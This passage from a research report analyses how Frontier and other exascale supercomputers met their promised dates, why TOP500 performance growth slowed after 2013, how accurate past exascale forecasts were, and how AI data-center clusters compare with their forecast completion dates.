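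The long preparation may have helped Frontier perform well afterwards. In 2023, Frontier was available to users 97.6 percent of the time, against a target of 80 percent for a new machine. Jobs that needed at least a fifth of the nodes used 79 percent of the computing time, against a target of 30 percent.

### On time, or seven years late

The table compares the main promises that applied to Frontier with what happened.

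| Promise | When made | Kind of date | What happened | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exascale by about 2015 | 2007 | DARPA's study question | 1.102 exaflop/s in May 2022 | About 7 years |
| One exaflop/s in 2018 | 2010 | Aspiration | 1.102 exaflop/s in May 2022 | About 4 years |
| First cabinets in fiscal year 2023 | November 2014 | Draft project plan | First cabinet on September 24, 2021 | At least a year early |
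| Delivery in 2021 | March 2017 and May 2019 | Project plan, then contract | Last cabinet on October 18, 2021 | None |
| Delivery and installation by July 2021 | Before the pandemic | Oak Ridge's schedule | Last cabinet on October 18, 2021 | About 3 months |
| Start of deployment by September 30, 2021 | December 2020 | Agency goal | First cabinet on September 24, 2021 | None |
| Full user operations on January 1, 2023 | March 2022 | Oak Ridge's schedule | April 5, 2023 | About 3 months |

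insideHPC wrote in October 2022 that exascale had "arrived on time", in the same article in which Whitt put the supply delay at about three months. The verdict is fair if the promise is the contract's, because 2021 is a whole year and a delivery that slips from July to October stays inside it. Bob Sorensen of Hyperion Research went further and praised the vendors for having "stuck to the schedule". That was too generous, although he had a point that they could easily have blamed the pandemic for a much longer delay. Neither of them could yet know that Oak Ridge would miss its date for opening the machine. Frontier also missed the 2021 debut as the world's fastest computer that the DOE had announced with the contract, by about five months.

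The seven-year figure counts from 2015, the year in DARPA's study question, which was never a promise. The gap between then and 2022 therefore reflects how far early hopes exceeded what chip technology and funding allowed. It has little bearing on how well HPE, AMD and Oak Ridge did their jobs.

Another way to compare the two is by slip ratio, the slip divided by the time from the promise to the promised date. Oak Ridge's July 2021 date was 26 months after the contract, so a three-month slip gives a ratio of about 0.1. For DARPA's date, eight years after the question, the ratio is about 0.9. Frontier's ratio is small partly because Oak Ridge made its promise late in the process. By May 2019 Cray and AMD had designs to offer, and experts from six laboratories had reviewed the technical proposals the year before. A schedule written with that information should be more accurate than a guess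 from 2007, whoever writes it.

### El Capitan

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had the same builder and chip designer as Frontier. The National Nuclear Security Administration signed a $600 million contract for it with Cray in August 2019 (Huotari, 2019, *NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer*). El Capitan passed one exaflop/s on the November 2024 list, 63 months after the contract, compared with 36 months for Frontier.

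Most of that difference may not be delay, because the DOE always planned for El Capitan to come later. The March 2017 plan scheduled the later machines to arrive in 2022. If El Capitan's cabinets had arrived at the end of 2022 and Livermore had then taken as long as Oak Ridge did, the machine would have reached an exaflop/s around August 2023. By that estimate it was about 15 months late, several times Frontier's delay. But the DOE made the 2017 plan before it had signed with a supplier, so the estimate is weak evidence of how the vendors performed. The computer Livermore eventually got is also a third faster than Frontier on HPL and about 10 percent more efficient.

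### Did buying three machines protect the national date?

When the DOE ordered Frontier, it expected Aurora to be the first American exascale computer. Route Fifty's *Energy orders up most powerful supercomputer* (2019) describes Frontier as the second of three, behind Aurora, which was due in 2021. After Intel disclosed its manufacturing delay in July 2020, the DOE could still deliver an exascale machine in 2021 because it had already ordered Frontier, with AMD's chips, for that year.

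Without Frontier, and with everything else unchanged, the country's first public exaflop/s would have been Aurora's in May 2024, two years later. El Capitan came six months after Aurora. Protecting the date therefore depended on timing as well as on having a second chip supplier, since a backup due two years after the original machine would have saved the program but still missed the date.

The DOE had planned for this kind of risk. Its budget requests for fiscal years 2023 and 2024 describe the different designs at Argonne and Oak Ridge as part of a strategy to "manage enterprise risk". Both requests were written after Aurora's trouble began, but the policy dates from at least 2017, when Argonne's machine was required to differ from Oak Ridge's. The purchase also protected the Exascale Computing Project, whose teams needed an exascale computer to prove that their software worked. They did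 so on Frontier while Aurora was unfinished.

This insurance cost the DOE little extra. The three contracts came to more than $1.7 billion, but Argonne, Oak Ridge and Livermore each needed a new computer for its own users, so the DOE would have bought most of this hardware anyway. The extra cost came mainly from preparing software for two kinds of GPU.

However, it covered only some of the risks. insideHPC's *Getting to Exascale*, from October 2020, shows that HPE was working on all three machines and AMD was supplying the chips for two. Frontier and Aurora both use the Slingshot network, so a serious flaw in it could have stopped both the backup and the machine it was meant to replace. Slingshot gave Oak Ridge months of trouble, and the last missing part in 2021 was an oscillator for its blades. Jeff McVeigh, who ran Intel's supercomputing group, said that Aurora's team had the same problems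 getting parts, and that Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, had joined calls with the heads of supply companies to get them.

Buying from both Intel and AMD protected the DOE against the failure of either company's chips, and Intel's chips failed. If AMD's GPUs had failed instead, Frontier and El Capitan would both have been late, and the DOE would have had to rely on Aurora. After Aurora slipped in 2020, only Frontier could meet the DOE's goal of starting deployment by September 30, 2021. Frontier's first cabinet arrived six days before that deadline.

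## Why did TOP500 growth slow after about 2013?

The combined speed of the 500 listed machines grew by about 82 percent a year until 2013 and has grown by about 40 percent a year since, even with the addition of Frontier, El Capitan and Aurora. Growth at the bottom of the list had already slowed in 2008. Until about 2020 the slowdown was mostly real, because each new generation of chips gave a smaller gain per watt and buyers stopped making up the difference with more chips. Since then the list has also become less complete, because most Chinese centers and nearly all AI companies do not submit results.

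### Three series, three rates

The list gives three series: the speed of the first machine, the speed of the 500th, and the sum of all 500.

| Series | Growth before the break | Growth after the break | Growth, November 2020 to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500th machine | 91% a year, to June 2008 | 55% a year, 2008 to 2015 | 14% a year |
| Sum of all 500 | 82% a year, June 1993 to November 2013 | 38% a year, to November 2020 | 42% a year |
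| First machine | 94% a year, June 1993 to June 2013 | 41% a year, to November 2020 | 31% a year |

The rates of 91 and 55 percent come from the list's compilers, Strohmaier and colleagues. The others are calculated from the first and last scores of each period. *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List* (Strohmaier 2018) gives the 1993 scores and marks the breaks in growth at June 2008 for the 500th machine and June 2013 for the sum of all 500 scores. The sum had reached 250 petaflop/s by November 2013 (Burt 2014, *China's Tianhe-2 Still World's Fastest Supercomputer*) and grew by only 23 percent over the following year. It was 2.43 exaflop/s in November 2020 (TOP500 2020) and is now 19.57 exaflop/s.

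A growth rate is easier to picture as a doubling time. Speed that grows 55 percent a year doubles in log 2 / log 1.55 = 1.58 years, or about 19 months. The same formula gives 13 months at 91 percent, 25 months at 40 percent, and more than five years at the 500th machine's recent 14 percent.

That last figure reflects a second slowdown, which began around 2019. The 500th machine's speed rose 42 percent in the year to June 2019, when it passed one petaflop/s. It was 1.32 petaflop/s in November 2020 and only 2.86 six years later.

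The speed of the top-ranked machine is a poor indicator of when growth changed, because it rises in steps. Tianhe-2, for example, held first place for three years from June 2013. The top speed grew 29 percent a year from Tianhe-2 to Summit in 2018, 73 percent a year from Summit to Frontier, and 19 percent a year from Frontier to LineShine.

Comparisons of the top-ranked machine with Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months to two years, also conflict. Sim, Khan and Vazhkudai (2020), in *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers*, put Summit at 18 times the speed that Moore's law predicted. The Next Platform (2019) wrote that the top machine should already have reached nearly 500 petaflop/s, more than three times Summit's score. Sim and colleagues started with the speed of the fastest machine of 1993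 and doubled it every 18 months. The Next Platform's line passes one exaflop/s in September 2020, so it doubles about every 15 months and is closer to the list's own earlier trend than to Moore's law. The growth rates in the table do not depend on where such a line starts.

### The end of Dennard scaling

Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's founders, attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. A transistor's power use is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), the square of its voltage, and its clock speed. Making transistors 1.4 times smaller in each direction cut capacitance and voltage by the same factor and let the clock run 1.4 times faster. Each transistor then used half as much power, and twice as many fitted in the same area, so the new chip did 2.8 times the work on the same power.

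In the mid-2000s, transistors became so small that they leaked too much current for the voltage to keep falling. With the voltage and clock speed fixed, a chip with twice as many transistors does twice the work but draws 1.4 times the power. Each generation therefore multiplies work per watt by 1.4, instead of 2.8 when the voltage could still fall. Chipmakers used the extra transistors to add processor cores, which speed up only programs that can divide their work among them.

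If this happened in the mid-2000s, it is odd that the sum's growth did not slow until about 2013. In a conference talk reported by The Next Platform (2019), Strohmaier attributed the delay to the different buyers at the two ends of the list. Companies own most of the machines near the bottom, and they care about speed per dollar. When they were disappointed by new chips, they postponed purchases or bought smaller systems. Government centers own most of the machines at the top, and their fairly stable annual budgets let them save for another year or two and buy a proportionally larger machine. This hid the problem until about 2013, when they could no longer extend the time between purchases.

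Sim and colleagues found that the gap between the fastest and median machines was widest in June 2013, when the fastest was almost 400 times as fast, and had narrowed to a little over 100 times by 2018. This supports the explanation that large centers kept expanding for five years after smaller buyers had stopped.

Data that Strohmaier and colleagues published in 2015 fit less well. They counted processor sockets, the places on a circuit board that each hold one processor, in new systems without accelerators. Speed per socket grew by 45 percent a year both before and after 2008. The number of sockets per new system grew by 29 percent a year before 2008 and only 7 percent a year afterwards. Together, these rates give growth of 87 percent a year before 2008 (1.45 × 1.29) and 55 percent afterwards (1.45 × 1.07), very close to the measured rates for the 500th machine. So the slowdown at the bottom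 of the list came almost entirely from slower growth in the number of processors per system.

The two findings can both be true. HPL divides easily among cores, so it gets nearly the full benefit of additional cores. Most commercial software gains less, and buyers who run it may have considered the new processors a worse buy than HPL scores indicate. Processors with more cores also used more power, which made large numbers of them expensive to run. The end of Dennard scaling may therefore have slowed the list's growth by leading people to buy fewer processors.

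### Electricity at the top

The largest machines can grow by drawing more power or by doing more work with each watt. Both kinds of growth have slowed since 2013, but growth in power has slowed more.

Slower growth in the top-ranked machine's power draw accounts for about two-thirds of the slowdown, and slower growth in efficiency accounts for the rest. These shares are measured on a logarithmic scale, where the two can be added. IBM's BlueGene/L, first on the list in November 2007, drew about 2.3 megawatts, judging by its HPL score and the efficiency that Sim and colleagues give. Tianhe-2 drew 17.8 megawatts in 2013. From BlueGene/L to Tianhe-2, in under six years, power rose nearly eightfold and efficiency ninefold, or about 44 and 48 percent a year. From Tianhe-2 to LineShine, in more than 13 years, power rose 2.4-fold and efficiency 27-fold, or about 7 and 28 percent a year. The shares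 are only approximate because they rest on three machines, and Tianhe-2 was unusually large for its time.

*TOP500 Meanderings* (Feldman, 2017) links the slowdown to limits on power. A center that outgrows its building's power supply has to build a bigger facility, wait for more efficient hardware, or send some of its work to the cloud, and each of these slows the list's growth. The DOE's 20-megawatt limit for exascale was a form of the same constraint.

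Slower progress in process nodes cannot explain either break in the growth trend, because speed per socket was still growing steadily in 2014 and the worst delays in Intel's 10nm and 7nm processes came later. Those delays probably slowed growth afterwards, since Aurora alone would have added about an exaflop/s to the list two years earlier if Intel had delivered on time.

Chip technology may matter more today than it did in 2013, judging by the efficiency ranking published with the TOP500. The best score was 18.4 gigaflops per watt in June 2018 and about 62 in June 2022, on Frontier's test system. In November 2026 the best was 73.3, on KAIROS in Toulouse. The top score therefore rose about 35 percent a year up to 2022 and about 4 percent a year since.

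The likely reason is that chip designers now prioritize the low-precision arithmetic used for AI. According to TOP500, the ten most efficient machines on the June 2026 list all used Nvidia's H100 or GH200 chips or AMD's MI300A. None used Nvidia's later B200, which gives SoftBank's CHIE-4 its unusually large gain from mixed precision. Buyers of the newest AI chips get far more low-precision speed but may gain little on HPL.

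Accelerators raised efficiency but did not restore the old growth rate. Sim and colleagues counted 139 TOP500 machines with accelerators in November 2018, and there are 291 now. The list's total performance grew by about 40 percent a year both before and after 2018. The Next Platform pointed out in 2019 that a center can gain from switching to accelerators only once, since accelerator clock speeds are not rising either.

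### Budgets and older machines

Growth at the bottom of the list stayed slow long after the economy recovered from the recession that began in 2007, which had been an early suspected cause of the slowdown. Feldman reports that in 2017 the research firm Hyperion forecast that spending on supercomputing servers would grow 5.8 percent a year, down from 7.3 percent in a forecast five years earlier. Its competitor Intersect360 had cut its forecast from 7.0 to 4.7 percent, although the older figure covered more than servers. A drop of about two percentage points in spending growth cannot have cut the list's growth by 40 points.

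Public spending on the largest machines rose. The contracts for Frontier and El Capitan were each worth at least three times the price that JASON gave in 2013 as typical for a large DOE machine. Budgets still limited growth because they could not rise fast enough to replace the gains that chips had once provided.

The timing of government purchases also affected growth in the years just after the break. The Next Platform wrote in July 2015 that growth had been at an all-time low for two years, and that the large machines national laboratories had ordered would not arrive until late 2016 to 2018. When some of them arrived, the list's total performance grew by 63 percent in the year to June 2018, then by 28 percent the year after.

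Owners are also keeping their machines longer. Until 2012, about 190 of the 500 systems on each list were new, according to Strohmaier and colleagues, a rate that would replace the whole list in about 16 months. At least 100 were new in November 2019, judging by how many places the last-ranked machine had fallen since June. About 47 were new in November 2023, according to the shares in ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023). At 27 new systems per list, replacing the whole list would take more than nine years.

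The average age of a listed system was 7.6 months before the slowdown, according to Strohmaier's slides, and The Next Platform reported in 2019 that it had leveled off at a little over 15 months. Using machines longer slows growth only while their average age is rising. If every center kept its machine a year longer but still bought the best hardware available, the list would fall a year behind and then grow as fast as before. The average age may be rising again now, because the number of new systems joining the list has fallen by three-quarters since 2019.

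Some of those delays may have been deliberate. In November 2019, when the list's total speed had grown by only 6 percent in six months, The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* suggested that smaller centers were waiting to see which exascale designs worked before ordering their own. If so, the exascale machines should have led to a wave of purchases. Growth did recover slightly after 2020, from 38 to 42 percent a year, but much of that came from the five exascale machines themselves, which now make up 38 percent of the total.

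### Machines that nobody submits

Missing Chinese systems are unlikely to have caused the slowdown of 2013. China's count fell from 76 in June 2014 to 61 that November, a drop equal to only 3 percent of the list. It then rose to 227 in November 2019, but the list's total performance grew by about 40 percent a year over that period, no faster than its average since 2013. China had 18 systems in November 2026, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026), but that fall came long after both breaks in the growth trend.

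Some of the 227 may not have belonged on the list. The Next Platform complained in 2019 that internet companies, cloud providers and other service firms, mainly in China and the United States, were submitting more and more machines that did no scientific computing. Companies ran HPL on part of a data center to improve their country's ranking. These entries pushed research machines off the bottom of the list and made the slowdown look milder than it was.

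Chinese centers largely stopped submitting results to the TOP500 in 2023, according to the Ukrainian magazine Computer Review, partly for security reasons and partly to avoid disclosing their designs to the United States. They kept building supercomputers. The magazine also cites media reports that LineShine's builders could submit a result without extra approvals because the machine had no state funding.

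To estimate how much this secrecy distorts the three series, suppose that China has five unlisted machines of one exaflop/s each, a generous reading of the "several" that insideHPC reported. Adding them would raise the TOP500 sum to about 24.6 exaflop/s and its annual growth since November 2013 from 40 to 42 percent. The effect on the date of the first exascale machine is greater, because the two Chinese systems reported for 2021 would have reached exascale before Frontier.

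The 500th machine's performance is more sensitive to missing Chinese systems. If the list included about 200 more of them, all faster than the current last machine, last place would go to a machine now ranked around 290th. Machines near that rank ran at about 5 petaflop/s on the June 2026 list, compared with 2.66 for the actual 500th. Performance at the 500th rank would then have grown about 25 percent a year since late 2019 instead of 14. That is an upper limit, and it is still less than half of the 55 percent a year that followed the 2008 break.

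### What the November 2026 list leaves out

The list published on November 16, 2026 had 27 new systems, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". The combined performance of all 500 systems rose by 4.4 percent in six months, from 18.73 to 19.57 exaflop/s. Tom's Hardware reports that the fastest new system, South Korea's Hanggang, scored 342.6 petaflop/s, equal to about two-fifths of that increase.

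Six months is too short to establish a new trend. Over the full year the sum grew by 31 percent, somewhat below its average since 2013, and nearly half of that growth came from LineShine. The score needed for 50th place also rose by 12 percent between June and November, and the score needed for last place rose by 7 percent.

Computing as a whole was growing much faster than the TOP500. Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months, which is faster than the TOP500 grew even before 2008. Epoch puts the world's installed AI capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Microsoft's Eagle, with 14,400 H100 chips, reaches 561.2 petaflop/s on HPL, or about 39 teraflop/s per chip. At that rate, 15 million chips would reach nearly 600 exaflop/s, 30 times the total for the entire list. The real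 figure would be lower, because an H100-equivalent measures low-precision speed and newer chips do less 64-bit arithmetic for the same rating, but even a fifth of 600 exaflop/s would be six times the list's total.

Almost none of this hardware appears in the ranking. Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500* noted in June 2025 that xAI's and OpenAI's machines were missing. Their owners have little reason to submit results, because HPL tests 64-bit arithmetic that their software seldom uses, and a run takes the whole machine away from paying work for hours. AI clusters are also not always built to run one job across every chip, as HPL requires. The list's compilers told ITPro that growth had shifted "from capability systems to capacity systems", meaning from machines designed for the largest single problems to machines that serve many users or jobs at once.

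The AI boom also affects the list by making it harder for research centers to buy hardware. ITPro attributes the lack of new systems to AI companies buying up memory and other components. These shortages leave scientists with less computing, whereas unreported company clusters make the list less complete without reducing the world's computing. Both reduce the number of newcomers, so that count alone can't separate them, and the compilers' explanation includes both.

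### Technology, public spending or participation

The slower growth in the list's total performance from 2013 to about 2020 reflects technology, in particular how much 64-bit speed a center could get from a limited supply of electricity. Extra entries from internet companies made growth in those years look faster than it was. Public spending determined when the large machines arrived and how large they were, but it was generally rising, so it explains the uneven growth better than it explains the slowdown.

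Performance growth of the 500th machine first slowed in 2008, reflecting how much commercial buyers valued new processors. The second slowdown, after 2019, had much more to do with which machines were submitted to the list. China's withdrawal could have lowered annual growth by up to 11 percentage points, and companies that once filled the lower half of the list with cloud servers have since spent their money on AI clusters that they do not submit.

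The sum now measures mainly public purchases of scientific computers, plus a few company machines such as Eagle. It is still a fairly good guide to how fast governments can get 64-bit computing, but a very poor one to how fast anyone can build an AI cluster. Forecasters can therefore learn only so much by extending the list's trend, especially since the three series now grow at 14, 31 and 42 percent a year.

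## Who forecast the exascale date well?

Forecasters who extended the TOP500's growth curve expected an exaflop/s between 2018 and 2020, two to four years before Frontier reached it in May 2022. People who estimated the money, power and development time such a machine would need came closer, and two of them predicted years in advance that it would arrive in 2022. But their reasoning was often weaker than the accuracy of their dates suggests, and they were lucky that the DOE changed its plans in 2017.

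### Extending the curve

Extending trends had worked well before. In 1997, when only one machine on the TOP500 list ran at a teraflop/s or more, Hans Meuer, one of the list's founders, predicted that all of them would within eight years. HPCwire's *A Decade and a Half of the TOP500* (2008) quotes him as fearing that his audience thought he was crazy, but the forecast came true in June 2005. In early 2008, projections put the first petaflop/s machine in November. *The TOP500 Project* (Meuer, 2008) reports that IBM's Roadrunner reached 1,026 teraflop/s in June, one list earlier than projected.

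The simplest version of the method uses only three dates. Gietl and Meuer (2009), in *The Top Trends in High Performance Computing*, counted eleven years from the first gigaflop/s machine in 1986 to the first teraflop/s machine in 1997, and another eleven to Roadrunner in 2008. Adding eleven more years gives 2019. Softpedia's *If it follows the same time frame as before, the exaflop system* had already previewed a conference in June 2008 at which Jack Dongarra was due to speak about exaflop systems "in the year 2019".

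Fitting a growth rate to the TOP500 list gives an exascale date of about 2018. The top machine's speed rose from 59.7 gigaflop/s in June 1993 to 33.9 petaflop/s in June 2013, or 94 percent a year. At that rate, the remaining factor of 29.5 to an exaflop/s would take log 29.5 / log 1.94 = 5.1 years, until July 2018. Kogge and Dally drew a similar line through the record machines and found that Frontier arrived four years later than the line projected. They also found that growth slowed in 2013, the last year used in this calculation.

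The forecast date depends on which past milestones the forecaster extrapolates from. insideHPC's *Exascale by 2018* (2012) used the growth rate from the first gigaflop/s to the first teraflop/s, 87.5 percent a year, to forecast exascale in mid-2019. It dated the first teraflop/s machine to 1996 instead of 1997, so its rate from teraflop/s to petaflop/s was 78 percent, which leads to 2020. Dongarra used the same two milestones in November 2012 and estimated "around 2020", according to CIO's *Top500 expects exascale computing by 2020* (2012).

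All of these dates were too early, but not absurdly so. A forecast of 2019 made in 2008 has a slip ratio of about 0.3, compared with 0.9 for DARPA's 2015. The method's larger weakness was that it was hard to notice when it stopped working. Gietl and Meuer had also expected a 100-petaflop/s system in 2016, and China's Sunway TaihuLight reached 93 in June of that year. Anyone who checked the forecast only against the top machine would have seen no reason to change it, although the list's total had been growing more slowly since 2013. The top machine's next twelvefold increase took six years, when it would have taken about four at the old pace.

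### Simon's bet with Lippert

Horst Simon knew the curve well as an editor of the TOP500, and he had helped write the 2007 town hall report on exascale computing. Two months after that report appeared, he used a different method in *Challenges on the Path to Exaflop/s Computing* (Simon, 2007), extending the trend in ten years of prices from bids to Berkeley Lab's computing center. He projected that a machine with a peak of one exaflop/s would cost about $750 million in fiscal year 2016 and $180 million in 2019. One that could sustain an exaflop/s on real scientific programs would still cost about $800 million in 2019, and he concluded that researchers could not afford sustained exascale computing before then.

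Even this forecast was optimistic about prices. The two figures for peak speed imply that performance per dollar would grow about 60 percent a year, cutting the price of a peak exaflop/s to about $43 million by fiscal year 2022. Frontier cost about $300 million per peak exaflop/s, although its contract also covered development work and support.

By 2010 Simon had become a skeptic. He bet $1,000 that nobody would have an exascale machine by 2019, and Thomas Lippert, head of the Jülich supercomputing center in Germany, took the other side. At a conference in Hamburg in June 2011, Lippert offered to double the stakes, according to Scientific Computing World's *Contrary bets on a computational future*. He pointed to three newly funded European projects and the computing network Europe was already building. Simon's argument then was mostly about money and coordination. He said that several American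 agencies had their own programs, that the budget had no room for the necessary research, and that "everyone is talking about exascale but nobody is doing anything about it".

In TOP500's *No Exascale for You!* (May 2013), Simon bet Lippert "$2,000 or €2000" that no system with an Rmax above one exaflop/s would take first place on the TOP500 by November 2019, though he added that he would rather lose. Simon won. *Are Supercomputers Going to Reach the Exaflop per Second Barrier Soon?* (Getov, 2020) reports that Summit led the November 2019 list with 148.6 petaflop/s, which was less than a sixth of what Lippert needed.

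The bet was a good test of the trend line but a poor test of Simon's ability to name a date. The line crossed an exaflop/s in 2018 or 2019, so he needed a delay of only a year or so to win, and he would have won whether exascale arrived in 2020 or 2035. The latest date he gave was loose. In 2015 he told Sieslack, in *A Chat with TOP500 Co-Author Horst Simon*, that he expected exascale systems by the mid-2020s.

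### Right about the date, partly wrong about the reasons

Simon's main claim in 2013 was that "straight line" extrapolation no longer worked, and he was right. He told Sieslack that he had first become convinced of a slowdown in 2012, a year before the break that Kogge and Dally later identified. He also predicted that moving data would use more energy than arithmetic and that memory would grow more slowly than speed, and Kogge and Dally list both among the concerns that proved valid.

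Simon's claim about energy efficiency was wrong. He called the recent gains "a one-time gain" from the switch to accelerators and simpler cores in 2010, and said "we're maxed out". But efficiency rose more than twentyfold from Titan to Frontier, and both machines used GPUs, so the gain came after the supposed one-time step. His slides *Exponential Technologies* (Simon, 2025) give El Capitan's performance as 1,742 petaflop/s on 29.6 megawatts, or 59 gigaflops per watt, and describe average efficiency on the list as "another exponential". He had qualified his claim in 2013 by saying that the gains would stop "in the absence of other new technology". Stacked memory and multi-chip packages could count as new technology, but with that exception he was predicting very little.

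Simon also started from the wrong number. He said the most efficient system needed one to two megawatts per petaflop/s, which would mean one to two gigawatts for an exaflop/s. But Titan needed a little under half a megawatt per petaflop/s, according to figures published at the time in ADMIN Magazine's *The Road to End-of-Scale*. If his figure had been correct and efficiency had stalled, nobody would have built an exascale machine in 2022 either, so his argument supported a much longer delay than the one that happened.

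His prediction about accelerators was also wrong. He was "willing to bet" that every top-ten system would use them by 2015. Slides from Russian Supercomputing Days (2021) show Fugaku in first place in June 2021 and Frontera also in the top ten, neither of which has accelerators. Fugaku was still seventh in Simon's 2025 slides. He was right about the direction, since four of the five exascale machines use accelerators, but he expected the change to finish far too soon.

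Simon also saw the HPL benchmark as an obstacle. He said runs already took 25 to 30 hours and would take five to six days at exascale, which no center could spare. But Aurora's record run took under four and a half hours. The length of a run depends on how large a problem fits in memory. Exascale machines have little memory for their speed, as Simon had warned, so even the largest problem that fits finishes quickly.

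### The people who said 2022

In September 2012, insideHPC's *The Exascale Timeframe* predicted that exascale would arrive in 2022. It described 2018 as a "stretch goal" chosen to rally the industry, never a guaranteed date, and argued that companies' claims that they would deliver by then were not credible at any reasonable price and power. It estimated that the machine would cost more than $200 million, not counting ten to twelve years of research funding, and argued that the field also lacked clear leadership. Technology leaders had already moved the goal to 2020 in their presentations, and most of them added that 2022 was more realistic.

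Dongarra also arrived at 2022, by changing his method. In March 2015 he told VR World (2015) that the technology would be ready around 2020 but that the United States would not deploy a machine until 2022, because the money would not be in place before then. "It's a question of money," he said. He was right about the year but only partly right about the reason, because the chips available in 2020 were still too inefficient for the 20-megawatt limit. His forecast was also not fully independent of the official one, because the DOE had already given Congress the 2022 date in 2013.

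Al Gara, Intel's chief exascale architect, based his forecast on how long such machines take to build. In June 2017 he said that Intel needed four to five years to get from a concept to a system and expected exascale "on that time scale", according to The Next Platform (2017), which meant between mid-2021 and mid-2022. Frontier reached exascale just inside that range, but Intel took almost seven years to get Aurora to exascale. Gara agreed with Dongarra about money, saying that in a decade of bidding Intel had "run out of dollars before we have run out of power".

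Some forecasts were much worse. A post in the Beowulf mailing list thread *Exascale by the end of the year?* repeats an HPCwire headline about a man who said he was building the first exascale system for 2014, when the fastest machine on the TOP500 list ran at 33.9 petaflop/s. Forecasters on Metaculus also did poorly. Greg's (2017) question there, *When will the first exaflop performer appear?*, drew 81 forecasters and closed at the end of 2018 with a community date of August 19, 2020, which was 21 months early. That date was less than 20 months away when the question closed, so the slip ratio is about 1.1, worse than that of a straight line drawn in 2008. The DOE was already promising its first machine for 2021, so the forecasters may have expected China to get there first. IEEE Spectrum's *Will China Attain Exascale Supercomputing in 2020?* (2020) reported that only China claimed it would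 reach exascale that year.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's later question, *Will the United States have the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2022?* (2021), doesn't test forecasts of the exascale date. Asked in July 2021, it covered only first place, which Frontier would have taken even without its exascale run.

The table compares the dated forecasts with Frontier's arrival.

| Made | Forecaster | Method | Date | Result against May 2022 |
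|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | Dongarra | Trend | 2019 | About 3 years early |
| February 2011 | Kogge | Constraints | A decade or more of work | Consistent |
| September 2012 | insideHPC | Cost and research time | 2022 | Right year |
| November 2012 | Dongarra | Trend | Around 2020 | About 2 years early |
| May 2013 | Simon | Constraints | Not by 2020 | Correct, with no upper limit |
| March 2015 | Dongarra | Funding | 2022, for the United States | Right year |
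| June 2017 | Gara | Development time | Mid-2021 to mid-2022 | Within range |
| End of 2018 | Metaculus users | Crowd estimate | August 2020 | 21 months early |

### What the good forecasters did differently

Forecasters who considered technical constraints saw that the trend line's date was too early, but they tended to overestimate the delay. In 2011, Kogge warned that an exascale machine "might not be possible anytime in the foreseeable future". ADMIN Magazine assumed that processor speed would double twice by 2020, so a machine of Titan's size would reach 80 petaflop/s, or generously 100. Summit passed both figures in 2018 using only slightly more power than Titan. As late as February 2020, Getov thought that reaching an exaflop/s from Summit would realistically require a tenfold gain in efficiency, but Frontier did it with a 3.6-fold gain.

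These writers underestimated how fast engineers would reduce the obstacles of their day. Those who extrapolated the trend assumed that engineers would always keep up with it. The most accurate dates came from people who asked how long the work would take and when someone would pay for it. Kogge did this too in the same article, where he wrote that success would need a coordinated effort over "a decade or more", which pointed to 2021 or later.

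It also helped to treat 2018 as a goal, because the laboratories' target was notional and would have misled a forecaster who read it as an engineering estimate. The insideHPC writer asked why the year had been chosen, and then had no reason to forecast a date close to it.

Some of the accuracy was luck, because nobody in 2012 could have known that the DOE would add its earlier machine in 2017, or that AMD's chips would work when Intel's were late. Without Frontier, 2022 would have been another overly optimistic forecast.

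The scoring also depends on the public record. If the two unlisted Chinese machines did pass an exaflop/s in spring 2021, the column's forecast of 2022 was a year late, Dongarra's earlier forecast of 2020 was about a year early, and the Metaculus crowd missed by only about eight months. Dongarra's 2015 forecast would be unaffected, because it was about the United States.

Eight forecasts are too few to rank the people who made them, and they are not a random sample. Dongarra made three of them, and he and Simon both edited the TOP500. The trade press recorded what well-known people said at conferences, and a bet between two laboratory leaders was more likely to be remembered than a date on a slide. The insideHPC column mentions companies that had promised exascale by 2018 but does not name them, and it advises readers to update their slides. Forecasters who did so removed the evidence of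 their mistakes, so the surviving record probably makes experts look better than they were.

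## Are AI clusters being finished on their announced dates?

Most large AI clusters are running late, usually by a few months. In November 2025, analysts published expected dates for six big American sites. Four reached their next milestone one to four months after the expected date, and a fifth, Meta's Prometheus, is at least six months late. The result for the sixth, a Microsoft site near Atlanta, is unclear. These delays are all much shorter than Aurora's, but nearly all concern early phases, and most of the planned capacity is not due until 2027 or 2028.

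### How outsiders date a cluster

Analysts at Epoch AI measure chillers and cooling towers in satellite images to estimate how much computing hardware an AI cluster's site could cool. They check the estimate against permits, company filings and sometimes drone video. They count a site as operational once documents or images indicate a finished building with power and cooling, which they assume by default happens 150 days after the roof is complete. Companies are less consistent. Some date a site from when it first draws power, while others wait until the computing clusters are online.

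An operational date in this sense means only that the chips are installed and have power. The owner may never plan to run one job on all of them, since many sites split their hardware among several users. The fair comparison for an AI site is therefore Frontier's three-month delivery delay, not the seven further months it took to reach an exaflop/s.

A power figure can refer to IT power, which is what the computing hardware needs, or to facility power, which also includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI puts facility power 20 to 50 percent higher. Companies that announce "a gigawatt" seldom specify which they mean. The estimates are also rough, with about 80 percent falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

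### Six sites against their forecasts

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast the month when each of five sites would pass one gigawatt of facility power, and when the first phase of a sixth would open. These forecasts are better benchmarks than company announcements because the analysts used the same method for every site and could already see the construction. The table compares the forecasts with later estimates, converted from IT power where necessary.

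| Site | Milestone | Forecast in November 2025 | Reached or now expected | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1 gigawatt | January 2026 | March 2026 | About 2 months |
| Colossus 2 (xAI, now SpaceXAI) | 1 gigawatt | February 2026 | June 2026 | About 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 1 gigawatt, "borderline" | March 2026 | Not by November 2026 | Unclear |
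| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | First phase | March 2026 | April 2026 | About 1 month |
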